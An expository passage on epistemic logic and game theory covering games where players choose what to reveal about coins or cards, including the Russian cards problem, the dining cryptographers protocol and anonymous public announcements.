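This is consistent with the result that players with positive goals have an equilibrium of maximal announcements in every situation, because that equilibrium can differ between situations. In HH, both players say "heads", while in HT, player 1 says "heads" and player 2 says "tails". No single informative combination of announcements is available in every situation.

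Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch call their theorem an impossibility result because it means that an informative equilibrium can never be common knowledge. This is correct if an equilibrium is a list of fixed sentences, but the players can still share a rule. Both can know that each will say how their coin landed, and know that the other knows this, without knowing which words they will hear. In the game of whole plans, this rule is a strategy.

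The problem does not arise in observation games. A player can follow the same strategy, "show your coin", however the coin has landed, so both players showing their coins is an equilibrium in all four situations.

### What positive goals leave out

Positive goals cannot describe any case in which a player benefits from keeping a secret. In the single-round game with opposed interests, the informed player could no longer guarantee herself anything once her opponent also knew the state. No positive goal can express this loss, because such a goal never becomes false when he learns the state.

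The results about disclosure therefore depend on how accurately we describe what a player wants. If we wrote the house buyer's goal as Kw₁p₂ and left out ¬Kw₂p₁, revealing her limit to the seller would be weakly dominant, even though it could cost her money. Van Ditmarsch and Simon call the class of games with positive goals "rather restricted" and find self-positive goals more interesting.

A player whose goal is not positive does not always have a reason to hide something. The man who hopes his sister will hide her divorce from their mother has the goal ¬Kw₃p₂, and he can show everyone his own coin without endangering that goal. What a player reveals can defeat her goal only if the goal requires someone to be ignorant of something she could reveal, as the buyer's does.

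## What an agent should reveal when it wants others not to know

The house buyer wants the seller to stay ignorant of her limit, and she can lose by revealing more. Part of the case for disclosure still applies to her, because she never loses when other people reveal more.

### Whose disclosures can do harm

Suppose that player 1's goal is self-positive on the narrow reading, so it requires others to be ignorant only of her own variables. Take any disclosures that make her goal true, and let the other players reveal more while she changes nothing. Her goal stays true for two reasons:

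- If the goal requires someone to know something, he still knows it after learning more.
- If the goal requires someone to be ignorant of her coin, the other players cannot end his ignorance, since their own coins tell him nothing about hers.

This fails on the broad reading. A man who hopes his sister will hide her divorce from their mother loses if she tells their mother.

The second reason also requires the coins to be independent. Suppose three colleagues share a $30,000 bonus and everybody knows the total. If two of them tell a friend what they received, he can work out the third colleague's share by subtraction. She wanted to hide only her own share and said nothing, but the others still revealed it. This cannot happen in an observation game, because every combination of values is possible at the start.

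Suppose her goal combines statements of the form "I know whether his coin shows heads" and "he does not know whether mine does", using only "and" and "or". Hiding her coin is then weakly dominant, because showing it teaches her nothing and can make a statement about his ignorance false. Van Ditmarsch and Simon state more generally that hiding everything is dominant for a player whose goal makes no positive demand about her own variables, which roughly means that she never needs anyone to know them.

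A player with two coins may want her opponent to know how one landed but not the other. She can then show the first coin and hide the second, since seeing one reveals nothing about the other. Her choice becomes difficult only if she wants him to know how the same coin landed in some cases but not in others.

### Learn and hide

In the house sale with two secretive sides, which we can call "learn and hide", player 1's goal is Kw₁p₂ ∧ ¬Kw₂p₁ and player 2's is Kw₂p₁ ∧ ¬Kw₁p₂. Each player wins only by hiding while the other reveals. They cannot both win, because player 1 needs to know whether p₂ is true and player 2 needs her not to know.

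As we saw from the game's table, hiding is weakly dominant for both players, and every combination except mutual disclosure is an equilibrium. Two of these three equilibria have a winner, but they are fragile. Suppose player 1 hides and player 2 reveals. If player 2 thinks there is even a small probability ε that player 1 will reveal, he expects ε from hiding and nothing from revealing, so he hides.

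Doubt leads the players to hide in this game, and both lose. The same kind of doubt led them to reveal and win in the sharing game, where each wanted both players to know both coins.

Choosing at random does not help. If player 2 reveals with any positive probability, player 1's only best reply is to hide for certain, so in every equilibrium at least one player always hides. The players could do better by tossing a third coin in public to decide which of them must reveal. Each would then win half the time instead of never. If the player who has to reveal is sure that the other will hide, he does equally well whether he reveals or hides, so the arrangement depends on his goodwill.

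### Not unless you tell me

Ann and Bill, who each want to keep a secret unless they learn the other's, have milder goals. Ann's is Kw₂p₁ → Kw₁p₂, or equivalently ¬Kw₂p₁ ∨ Kw₁p₂, so she wins if she keeps her secret or learns Bill's. In learn and hide, she had to do both.

| | Bill hides | Bill reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hides** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann reveals** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hide and one in which both reveal. Both players win in either, but only hiding is safe. If Ann hides, she wins whatever Bill does. If she reveals, she wins only if he reveals too, so a probability ε that he will hide reduces her expected result from 1 to 1 − ε. The equilibrium in which both reveal is therefore stable only if each player is certain that the other will reveal.

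The players also have no reason to take this risk, because they already win by saying nothing. Ann's goal rules out Bill learning her fact without her learning his, but it gives her no reason to seek an exchange. If we add that she wants to learn Bill's fact, her goal becomes (Kw₂p₁ → Kw₁p₂) ∧ Kw₁p₂. This is equivalent to Kw₁p₂ alone, because the conditional is true whenever she knows his fact. Her own disclosure then makes no difference to whether she achieves her goal, and if Bill's goal changes in the same way, all four combinations of their choices are equilibria.

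Neither version describes someone who would prefer to keep her secret but would give it up to learn his. This preference involves more than two levels of success, which a true-or-false goal cannot express. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch mention a possible extension to weighted formulas, which give different values to different parts of a goal. For example, each player could get 2 points for learning the other's fact and 1 point for keeping their own secret.

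| | Bill hides | Bill reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hides** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Ann reveals** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Hiding is now strictly better in both columns, so mutual hiding is the only equilibrium. Each player gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get from an exchange.

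### When a player can infer the other's secret

So far, neither player has known anything about the other's coin at the start. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch first present Ann and Bill's goals in a model with only three situations, where a player can start out knowing the other's coin. It is as if a referee had looked under both cups and truthfully announced that at least one coin shows heads. This rules out TT and leaves HH, HT and TH. A player whose coin shows tails knows that the other coin shows heads, while a player with heads remains unsure.

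Ann and Bill then simultaneously announce how their coins landed or say nothing informative. Their goals are the same as before. The paper appeared more than a decade before the term "self-positive", but both goals fit the definition, even on the narrow reading. The table gives Ann's result first.

| Situation | Who can infer the other's coin | Both silent | Only Ann speaks | Only Bill speaks | Both speak |
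|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Neither | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| HT | Bill | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| TH | Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In HT, Bill knows how Ann's coin landed before anybody speaks, so she cannot keep it from him by staying silent. She wins only if he tells her how his own coin landed, while he wins whatever either of them does.

Each row is a separate game. In HH neither player knows which game they are playing, because Ann cannot tell HH from HT and Bill cannot tell HH from TH. Bill can truthfully announce heads in HH but only tails in HT, so Ann does not know what he can say. In HT only Bill knows which game it is, and in TH only Ann does.

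The players therefore need plans that cover every situation. Ann must decide whether to speak if she has heads and whether to speak if she has tails, which gives her four plans. Bill also has four. As before, the score of a pair of plans is its average result over all situations.

The analysis includes situations that a player can rule out, because another player may consider them possible. If Ann has heads, she knows that the situation is not TH. But if Bill has heads too, he considers TH possible, so his choice depends on what Ann would do there. To predict his choice, she has to consider what she would do if she had tails.

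The averages lead to the same equilibria as a Bayesian game, the standard model of players with private information. A Bayesian game treats Ann with heads and Ann with tails as separate players, each of whom averages only over the situations she considers possible.

The next table shows in how many of the three situations each player wins, again with Ann first. Bold type marks the equilibria.

| | Bill never speaks | Bill speaks only with tails | Bill speaks only with heads | Bill always speaks |
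|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann never speaks** | **2, 2** | **3, 2** | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Ann speaks only with tails** | **2, 3** | **3, 3** | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Ann speaks only with heads** | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | **2, 2** | **3, 2** |
| **Ann always speaks** | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | **2, 3** | **3, 3** |

In four of the eight equilibria, both players keep silent when they have heads:

- Neither ever speaks.
- Ann never speaks, and Bill speaks only with tails.
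- Bill never speaks, and Ann speaks only with tails.
- Both speak only with tails.

In the other four, both speak when they have heads:

- Both speak only with heads.
- Ann speaks only with heads, and Bill always speaks.
- Bill speaks only with heads, and Ann always speaks.
- Both always speak.

The players must do the same thing with heads but can do anything with tails. A player with tails already knows the other coin, so she wins whether or not she speaks. A player with heads must consider HH, where the results are the same as in the original game and the two players must match.

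A player with tails can therefore help the other by speaking, without hurting their own chances. Each player wins in two situations out of three if neither ever speaks, but in all three if both speak only with tails. Both strategies are weakly dominant, so a player takes no risk by helping this way.

Without the referee's announcement, TT is possible again, and only two equilibria remain, one in which neither player ever speaks and one in which both always speak. A player with tails no longer knows the other coin, so she too risks speaking alone. If both stay silent, both now win in all four situations. The referee thus harms two players who never speak, although he says nothing that favours either of them, because in HT and TH he lets the player with tails infer the other's coin.

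### Exchange in small steps

If the players take turns, the second can respond to what the first has revealed. In "not unless you tell me", without the referee, taking turns doesn't make it any safer for Ann to show her coin. If she shows it first, Bill has already won and has no reason to show his. If she hides it, he wins only by hiding his too. Her position is worse when the players score points, because once she reveals her fact, Bill gets 3 points for hiding his and only 2 for revealing it.

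People who distrust each other sometimes solve this problem by exchanging information a little at a time. Van Ditmarsch and Simon suggest that future research study such negotiations as repeated observation games. To see what small steps can achieve, suppose Ann and Bill have ten facts each. A player gains 2 points for every fact learned and loses 1 for every fact given away, so a complete exchange is worth 10 points to each.

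If Ann reveals all ten facts at once and Bill gives her nothing, she loses 10 points. If they take turns revealing one fact each, with Ann going first, she can stop as soon as Bill fails to answer, so she loses at most 1 point. This works only if the secret can be divided, and some secrets, such as the result of a coin toss, can't be revealed in parts.

They also don't guarantee that the exchange will happen. Once Bill has Ann's tenth fact, he has nothing more to gain from her, so he keeps his own tenth fact and ends up with 11 points instead of 10. If Ann expects this, she won't give him her tenth fact. Bill then has no reason to give her his ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier fact, so Ann gives nothing.

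This argument requires both players to know which round is the last. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that Ann stops for good if Bill fails to answer. Let V be the value to Bill of answering now and in every later round. He loses 1 point immediately, and with probability δ he receives another fact and faces the same choice again:

V = −1 + δ(2 + V), so V = (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

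If Bill stops, he gets 0 from then on, so he does at least as well by answering when δ is 1/2 or more. So an exchange can continue between players who care only about their own points, as long as each fact is likely enough to lead to another.

When agents take turns, it also matters who learns first. In *Question–Answer Games*, Ågotnes, van Benthem and colleagues describe two spies who each want to discover a secret before the other does. They write one spy's goal as "if you know the secret, I know it", which has the same form as Ann's goal. But this formula describes only the final state of knowledge, so if both spies end up knowing the secret, both win, no matter who found out first.

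The language needs a way to refer to time in order to express "before". Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) study turn-based games whose goals can combine knowledge with temporal operators such as U ("until"). Ann's goal could then be ¬Kw₂p₁ U Kw₁p₂, which means that she will at some point know Bill's coin and that he will not know hers until then. If Bill has the corresponding goal, both can win only by learning at the same moment. They can do this by exchanging envelopes, but not by showing their coins one after the other.

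Taking turns makes the set of possible plans much larger. If Bill moves second, he may have seen nothing, heads or tails, and his own coin may show either side. That makes six cases and 2⁶ = 64 plans, instead of the four he has when both choose at once. Maubert and colleagues consider longer games in which one team pursues a goal and the other tries to prevent it. No algorithm can decide in general whether the first team has a winning strategy. The problem becomes solvable if all actions are public, but solving it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Since one team wins exactly when the other loses, we cannot use their results to determine when two people like Ann and Bill will agree to an exchange that benefits both.

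### Asking instead of telling

In question–answer games, each player chooses a question to ask, and the other must truthfully reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Ågotnes and colleagues require an answer because a player who could lose by answering would otherwise have no reason to do so. They see this rule as a formal version of the everyday expectation that you must give information to get it. To keep the analysis simple, each player writes down one question, and the two exchange their questions in envelopes, then their answers in the same way.

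The duty to answer lets the asker control the disclosure. When we apply it to our two games, with one coin each and no referee, each player asks either about the other's coin or about something trivial.

| Game | Weakly dominant if owners decide what to reveal | Outcome | Weakly dominant if askers decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn and hide | Hide | Neither learns and both lose | Ask | Both learn and both lose |
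| Not unless you tell me | Hide | Neither learns and both win | Ask | Both learn and both win |

In "learn and hide", player 1 can no longer protect her secret, so her best move is to ask and hope that player 2 does not. In "not unless you tell me", Ann is certain to win by asking, because she then knows Bill's coin. Mutual disclosure was risky when the owners decided, but it is now the safe outcome. The players' goals have not changed, so the advice to hide depends on who controls the disclosure as well as on what the players want.

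A player who wants to inform someone may be worse off under these rules, because he cannot speak unless asked. Ågotnes and colleagues give an example with the same three situations as the referee's game. Ann wants Bill to know that her coin shows heads only if she knows that his does. Bill wants her to know that his coin shows tails. He can achieve this only in HT, and only if she asks. Ann loses in HT whatever she does, but she cannot tell it from HH. In HH, asking protects her if Bill asks about her coin. If she always asks, she wins in two of the three situations and Bill wins in one.

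Choosing a good question can also be harder than choosing a good announcement. A player with a positive goal always knows her best announcement, but her best question depends on what the other player knows. Suppose Bill has two coins and Ann, who wants to know both, may ask one question. If both show heads, she should ask whether both show heads, and if both show tails, whether both show tails. In every situation, some question would give her complete knowledge, but she cannot tell which one. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that if both players have positive goals, the game has an equilibrium in every situation, and they add that the players may not know which questions make up that equilibrium.

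Questions can also give information away. Someone who asks a sincere question does not know the answer and thinks that the other person might. Ågotnes and colleagues describe both conditions but then drop them for simplicity, so their players may ask about things they already know. If we keep the conditions, every question reveals that the asker meets them. A house buyer who asks for the seller's lowest price shows him that she has not learned it elsewhere.

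In the referee's game, a sincere question reveals even more. If Ann has tails, she already knows that Bill has heads, so she can sincerely ask about his coin only if she has heads. Bill can therefore work out from her question how her coin landed. If he has to answer, she still reaches her goal, because she learns his coin. If he may refuse, she may reveal her coin without learning his. Without the referee's announcement, the question is harmless, because Bill already knows that Ann has not seen his coin, whichever way hers landed.

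## Telling one listener while keeping another ignorant

In an observation game, Anne can show Bill a coin without letting Cath see which side is up. If everybody hears everything Anne says, she can inform Bill and keep Cath ignorant only by saying something from which Bill learns more than Cath does. She can do this when Bill and Cath already know different things.

### The Russian cards problem

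Seven cards are numbered 0 to 6. Anne and Bill each draw three, and Cath gets the last one. Everybody knows this, but each player sees only their own cards. Anne and Bill want to tell each other their hands through truthful statements that Cath also hears, without Cath learning who holds any card except her own.

*Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem* traces the puzzle to Kirkman in 1847. The puzzle attracted new interest after the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad of 2000. Hans van Ditmarsch named it in *The Russian cards problem* (2003) because he thought it came from the Olympiad.

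Suppose Anne holds cards 0, 1 and 2 (written 012), Bill holds 345 and Cath holds 6. There are 140 possible deals. Anne and Bill each consider four of them possible, because neither knows which of the four cards they can't see is Cath's. Cath considers 20 possible.

To write Anne's goal as a formula, we number Anne, Bill and Cath as players 1, 2 and 3. Let aₓ mean "Anne holds card x" and bₓ mean "Bill holds card x". For every card x, Anne wants:

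Kw₁bₓ ∧ Kw₂aₓ ∧ ¬K₃aₓ ∧ ¬K₃bₓ

The first two parts require Anne and Bill to know each other's hands. The last two require Cath to be ignorant, and in normal form they become K̂₃¬aₓ ∧ K̂₃¬bₓ. Both K̂ operators are Cath's, so the goal is self-positive. It is so only on the broad reading, because Anne also wants to protect Bill's cards. We cannot use the stronger ¬Kw₃aₓ, since Cath already knows that Anne does not hold card 6.

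If the goal were positive, Anne could simply name her cards. Here, naming them would tell Cath the whole deal, because she could work out Bill's hand from Anne's and her own.

### Statements that give Anne away

Suppose Anne says, "I have 012 or Bill has 012." An onlooker who could see all the cards could safely say that Anne or Bill has 012, because Cath would not know which of them had 012 and which had 345.

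However, Anne cannot see Bill's cards, so she can know her statement is true only if she has 012 herself. With any other hand, she would have to know that Bill has 012, but she always considers four hands possible for him. Cath can work this out and learns the whole deal. In *Keeping secrets with public communication*, van Ditmarsch (2002) analyses a similar statement, "If you don't have 0, then I have 012", which fails for the same reason.

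He also reports a result by Ben Handley that makes such failures easier to find. Any truthful statement by a player in this problem is equivalent to a list of hands the player might have. If Anne says "I have 012 or Bill has 012", the list has only one hand on it.

Other statements leave Cath ignorant until she considers what Anne was trying to do. *The case of the hidden hand* (van Ditmarsch, 2004) gives the example "I have 0 or 1." Cath has neither card, so she cannot tell from the words alone which of them Anne has. But if Anne had only one of them, then for all Anne knew, Cath held the other and would learn Anne's card from the statement. If Cath knows that Anne takes no such risks, she can conclude that Anne has both cards.

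The same thing happens if Anne says, "I have 012 or none of these cards." That leaves five possible hands for Anne: 012, 345, 346, 356 and 456. Cath holds 6, so she can rule out the last three. Either Anne has 012 and Bill has 345, or the other way round, so Cath doesn't know who holds any of the other six cards.

She can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose Anne had 345. She would have considered it possible that Cath held 0.
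2. With card 0, Cath would have known that Anne did not have 012, and therefore that Anne had none of these cards.
3. Cath would then have known that Bill held 1 and 2.
4. Anne does not want to take that risk, so she would not have made the statement with 345.
5. She must therefore have 012.

With 012, Anne takes no such risk. Whichever card Cath holds, she can use the words alone to narrow Anne's hand only to two possibilities, which share no card.

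The leak depends on Anne's wish to protect Bill's cards. If she cared only about her own, she could have made the same statement while holding 345, because Cath would not have learned any of Anne's cards from it, and so Cath could not have ruled out 345. In this example, what Cath can infer depends on whether Anne's goal is read narrowly or broadly.

"Cath does not know anybody's cards" is true after Anne's statement, but it becomes false once Cath realises that Anne made sure of it. A Moore sentence likewise becomes false when someone announces it.

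Anne may also succeed by luck. Suppose she says, "I don't have 6", and Bill replies, "Neither do I." Anne and Bill then know that Cath has 6, so they can work out each other's hands, and Cath has learned nothing. But Anne didn't know that Cath had 6. If Cath had held 3, 4 or 5, she would have learned from Anne's statement that Bill had 6. Anne lacks four cards, and naming any one of them would have failed in three of the four deals she considered possible.

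### What makes an announcement safe

These failures show that Cath's ignorance after an announcement is not enough. Anne must know that Cath will be ignorant, Cath must be unable to use the fact that Anne knows this, and so on. Van Ditmarsch therefore requires common knowledge. If φ is what Anne says and "ignorant" stands for the statement that Cath knows none of Anne's or Bill's cards, the announcement is safe when this formula is true:

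K₁φ ∧ [K₁φ]C ignorant

The first half means that Anne knows φ. The second half means that after everybody learns that she knows it, Cath's ignorance is common knowledge (C) among all three players.

A safe announcement keeps the secret even if everybody knows that Anne wants to keep it. From Anne's intentions, Cath can infer that Anne has made sure Cath stays ignorant. After a safe announcement, this is already common knowledge, so the inference does not rule out any deal.

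To solve the problem, Anne and Bill need a series of safe announcements after which it is common knowledge that they know each other's hands. Knowing them is not enough, because if others are unsure whether Anne knows Bill's hand, a later remark that reveals whether she does may also reveal cards to Cath.

### A list of five hands

Anne can solve the problem by saying, "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135, 246." Bill holds 345, so he can rule out every hand that contains one of his cards:

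- 034 contains 3 and 4.
- 056 contains 5.
- 135 contains 3 and 5.
- 246 contains 4.

Only 012 is left, so Bill knows Anne's hand and can infer that Cath has 6.

This would have worked with any other hand Bill could have held. Any two hands on the list share at most one card, so together they contain at least five of the seven cards and leave out at most two. Bill holds three cards, so he can always rule out at least one of the two hands because it contains a card of his, and he is never left with two possibilities.

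Anne did not know Cath's card, so we have to check whether the announcement is safe for every card Cath might have held.

| Cath's card | Hands she can rule out | Hands left for Anne |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 012, 034, 056 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 012, 135 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 012, 246 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 034, 135 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 034, 246 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 056, 135 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 056, 246 | 012, 034, 135 |

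In each row, every card Cath does not hold appears in at least one of the remaining hands and is missing from at least one, so she cannot know whether Anne or Bill has it. In the last row, for instance, 0 is in 012 and 034 but not in 135. Since this holds in all seven rows and everybody can check it, Cath's ignorance is common knowledge.

Bill now replies, "Cath has 6." Anne can infer that he has the remaining cards, 345. Cath learns nothing from the reply, because she already knew her own card and that Bill could work it out. *A Distributed Computing Perspective of Unconditionally Secure Information Transmission* (2020) extends this to other deals in which the players hold all the cards. Whenever the first announcement informs Bill and is safe, he can answer by naming Cath's cards.

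Anne can also announce the remainder when the sum of her cards is divided by 7, which is 3 for 012. All seven cards add up to 21, a multiple of 7. Bill's cards add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 5. The two remainders add up to 8, so Cath must have card 6, the only card that brings the total to a multiple of 7. For Cath, the remainder 3 is equivalent to another list of five hands: 012, 046, 136, 145 and 235.

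### Shorter and longer lists

Dropping 246 from Anne's first list can affect Cath even if she holds 6 and never considered that hand possible. The announcement itself still leaves her with 012, 034 and 135. But if Cath had held 0, she would have been left with 135 alone, so a careful Anne would not have used the shorter list with 135. If Cath had held 1, she would have been left with 034 and 056, which both contain 0, so Anne would not have used it with 034 either. That leaves only 012, and in *The case of the hidden hand*, van Ditmarsch concludes that Cath learns Anne's whole hand. But the list is also risky with 012, because if Cath had held 3, she would have been left with 012 and 056 and would have known that Anne had 0. A careful Anne would therefore never use this list.

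A longer list can cause trouble too. Suppose Anne adds 245. If Bill had 013, he could not tell whether she had 245 or 246. In the actual deal he still learns her hand, and Cath's ignorance is still common knowledge. But suppose everybody also knows that Anne plans to solve the problem with one announcement and one reply. They can then rule out 245 and 246, because if Anne had held either hand, Bill might not have understood this list and she would not have used it. This leaves the unsafe list of four, so Anne's known wish to inform Bill can also make her announcement unsafe.

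Everybody can rule out the extra hand, 245, even if nobody assumes that one reply will be enough. Van Ditmarsch asks whether Anne and Bill could ever finish the exchange if she had 245 and he had 013. Bill would have 2²² possible replies, more than four million. Van Ditmarsch groups them by their effects and shows that none leads to a solution. Anne would not start an exchange that might get stuck, so the original list of five hands remains. *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem* presents a later protocol in which, after the first announcement, it really isn't common knowledge that one more step can finish the exchange.

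### Ignorance and probability

Cath does learn something from the list of five. It leaves her with 012, 034 and 135 as Anne's possible hands. If these are equally likely, the probability that Anne has card 0 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The same is true of cards 1 and 3, while for cards 2, 4 and 5 it falls to 1/3. Cath still counts as ignorant because she isn't certain about any card.

Another of van Ditmarsch's solutions avoids this. Anne says that her hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236 and 245. Cath can rule out the three hands that contain 6, which leaves 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each of the other six cards appears in two of these four hands. Cath has learned which combinations are possible, but if the hands are equally likely, her probability that Anne has any given card is still 1/2.

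In *Keeping secrets with public communication*, van Ditmarsch contrasts such exchanges with public-key cryptography, where eavesdroppers cannot discover the secret because the calculation is too difficult. Cath could not discover the cards even with unlimited computing power, because she does not have enough information.

### Positive statements that preserve ignorance

As in many of the protocols mentioned earlier, the goal requires that one listener stay ignorant, but the messages are positive. Anne's announcement has the form "I know that my hand is one of these five", and Bill's, "I know that Cath has 6." The need to keep Cath ignorant affects only which positive statements they choose.

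This works because Cath is ignorant from the start, so Anne and Bill only have to avoid ending her ignorance. Van Ditmarsch's *To Be Announced* describes many security protocols as starting from a situation where someone is ignorant, with every later change being positive.

A positive sentence can still be harmful. "I have 012 or none of these cards" is positive, but it reveals Anne's cards because everybody knows that she wants to keep Cath ignorant. Her intention adds an unspoken statement about ignorance to the announcement. If the announcement is safe, nobody learns anything new from this addition, and listeners learn only the positive content of what she said.

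### The dining cryptographers

Anne and Bill rely on Cath having a different hand from theirs. When listeners do not already know different things, speakers can use coins to create such a difference. *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) uses this idea to hide who sends a message when everybody can trace every transmission. In its opening story, quoted in *The Dining Cryptographers in Cyberspace* (Westrope, 1998), the three cryptographers know that if none of them has paid for their dinner, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has. They want to find out whether one of them has paid, but not who.

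Let us call the diners Dora, Emil and Fay. They proceed as follows:

1. Each pair of diners tosses a fair coin that the third cannot see. Each diner therefore sees two of the three coins.
2. Each diner compares the two coins. A diner who has not paid says truthfully whether they are the same or different. A diner who has paid says the opposite.
3. Everybody counts how many diners said "different". If the number is even, the NSA has paid. If it is odd, one of the diners has.

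Suppose that Dora and Emil's coin shows heads, Emil and Fay's shows tails, and Fay and Dora's shows heads.

| Diner | Coins the diner sees | Statement if the NSA paid | Statement if Emil paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Heads, heads | Same | Same |
| Emil | Heads, tails | Different | Same |
| Fay | Tails, heads | Different | Different |
| Number of "different" | | 2 | 1 |

The count is even if nobody at the table has paid, because the three coins form a circle, and going around it back to the first coin takes an even number of switches between heads and tails. A single payer changes one statement, which makes the count odd.

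If Emil paid, Dora hears him say "same" and Fay say "different", so she knows that one of them paid. To find out which, she would need to see the coin Emil and Fay share. If it shows heads, Emil told the truth and Fay paid. If it shows tails, Fay told the truth and Emil paid. The coin is fair, so the statements give Dora no reason to suspect either of them more than before. For the same reason, Fay cannot tell whether Emil or Dora paid.

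Let e stand for "Emil paid" and q for "one of the three diners paid", and number Dora, Emil and Fay as players 1, 2 and 3. If Emil has paid, his goal is:

Kw₁q ∧ Kw₃q ∧ ¬K₁e ∧ ¬K₃e

The last two parts become K̂₁¬e ∧ K̂₃¬e, so this goal is self-positive. Only Emil knows at the start whether e is true, so the goal fits the narrow reading too, unlike Anne's goal of protecting Bill's cards.

Emil's wish for anonymity can be common knowledge without giving him away. The diners agree beforehand what to say in every case, so his statement does not depend on how well he thinks he can hide. Whatever the coins show, a diner who has not paid cannot tell which of the other two did. So knowing that Emil wants anonymity does not let anyone rule out a case.

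The protocol requires the diners to follow the rules and keep their coins private. In a larger group sitting in a circle, each diner shares one coin with each neighbour. A payer's two neighbours could expose him by comparing what they saw, because between them they know both of his coins. In practical uses, Chaum replaces the coins with secret keys. He describes the method as unconditionally secure if the participants use each key only once, but secure only in the weaker, cryptographic sense if they use public keys.

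### Messages without a name

At the dinner, everybody hears who makes each statement, but nobody can tell which statement is the payer's lie. On a message board, people can read a statement without knowing who wrote it. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) studies what readers learn from such a statement. In its basic example, a group of people enter a classroom and find that one of them has written a true statement on the blackboard.

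Readers learn that the statement is true and that somebody in the group knew it, but they learn less than if the author had signed it. To represent this, Ågotnes and colleagues replace each situation with several copies, one for each person who knows the statement there and so could have written it. The author knows that she wrote it. Everybody else can tell two possible authors apart only from what they already know.

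An unsigned message may still reveal its author. If you write something that I know only you could know, I can identify you. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore call such a message pseudo-anonymous when nobody assumes that its author wants to stay anonymous.

They then make the author's wish for anonymity common knowledge. At least three people must now know the statement, because if only two did, the one who didn't write it would know that the other had.

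Even three may be too few. Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tess all know a piece of gossip, but Rosa is not sure whether Tess knows it. The words alone would not identify an author, because each of the three would have two suspects. But the known wish for anonymity changes this:

1. Rosa fears that only she and Sam know the gossip. Sam could then identify her, so she won't write it.
2. Sam and Tess know that Rosa has this doubt, so they can rule her out as the author.
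3. This leaves only Sam and Tess as possible authors, and each could identify the other.

So none of the three can write the gossip and be certain of staying anonymous. A message that seems to protect its author becomes unsafe once readers consider what she wanted, as with "I have 012 or none of these cards".

Ågotnes and colleagues solve this with a definition that refers to itself. A statement φ is safe if there are three people who each know that φ is true and safe. In symbols, with ▲φ for "φ is safe" and E_G for "everyone in G knows", this is:

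▲φ ↔ ⋁ E_G(φ ∧ ▲φ)

The large ∨ means the condition must hold for at least one group G of three people. To avoid a circular definition, Ågotnes and colleagues take the largest set of situations that satisfies the condition. The condition then requires that three people know φ, that three people know that three people know φ, and so on without end.

Common knowledge of φ among three people is enough for safety, but the definition requires less, because the three people may differ from step to step. In one example, Rosa knows that she and Sam could safely write the message, but not whether the third person who could is Tess or someone else.

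Ågotnes and colleagues prove that after a safe anonymous message, it is common knowledge that only the author knows who wrote it. They also prove that the message changes what people know about the original facts in the same way as a public announcement of ▲φ. Because readers know the author wants to stay anonymous, they learn φ and also that enough people knew it, knew that enough others knew it, and so on.

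Ågotnes and colleagues also show that one can translate every formula about pseudo-anonymous messages into ordinary epistemic logic. For safe anonymous messages, one needs to add only ▲ to that logic. They give a complete set of axioms and rules for the logic with ▲, from which one can derive every formula that is always true.

The parallel with Russian cards has a limit. A safe announcement about cards has the same effect as the plain announcement followed by a second one, that Cath's ignorance is common knowledge. Ågotnes and colleagues show that we cannot build a safe anonymous message in the same way, by adding that only the author knows who wrote it, however often we repeat the addition. In the gossip example, the repetitions rule out the situation in which Tess does not know the gossip. All three people then remain possible authors, and nobody can identify the real one. But this does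 not help Rosa, because she could not rule out that situation when she had to decide whether to write.

The definition also assumes that readers do not pool what they know. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest that a stronger version could use distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members combined their information. That version would cover readers who work together to identify the author, as the payer's two neighbours could at the dinner table.

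## What silence gives away

Cath could learn from Anne's words by considering what Anne wanted to achieve with them. People can learn from silence in the same way. Suppose a player would show her coin if it landed heads. If she stays silent, anyone who knows this can infer that it landed tails. The theory of observation games does not model such inferences, although they can expose a secret that its owner never mentions.

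### Show heads, hide tails

The problem appears in the game of Odd and Even. Odd, who is player 1, wins if exactly one player learns how the other's coin landed, and Even wins otherwise. As we saw, no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Van Ditmarsch and Simon find an equilibrium by letting each player's choice depend on the coin. Both players show heads and hide tails.

| Situation | Odd | Even | Who sees the other's coin | Winner |
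|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Shows | Shows | Both | Even |
| HT | Shows | Hides | Only Even | Odd |
| TH | Hides | Shows | Only Odd | Odd |
| TT | Hides | Hides | Neither | Even |

Suppose Odd has heads, so he considers HH and HT possible. If he follows the plan, he loses in HH and wins in HT; hiding his coin instead reverses these results. Either way he faces one win and one loss, as he does with tails. Even is in the same position, so neither player has a reason to switch under the pessimist's, optimist's or realist's rule. The plans fail only under the "maximal" rule, under which one better result is enough reason to switch.

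Van Ditmarsch and Simon compare these plans to choosing at random, as players do in the game of matching pennies. Each player has tossed a fair coin, so a player who shows the coin only if it landed heads will show it half the time, and the other player cannot predict when.

### What a listener can infer from the plan

Now suppose each player knows the other's plan. In TT, Odd hides his coin. Even knows he would have shown heads, so she concludes he has tails. He can draw the same conclusion about her. In every situation, each player either sees heads or infers tails from silence, so both always know both coins. Even wins all four situations and Odd wins none.

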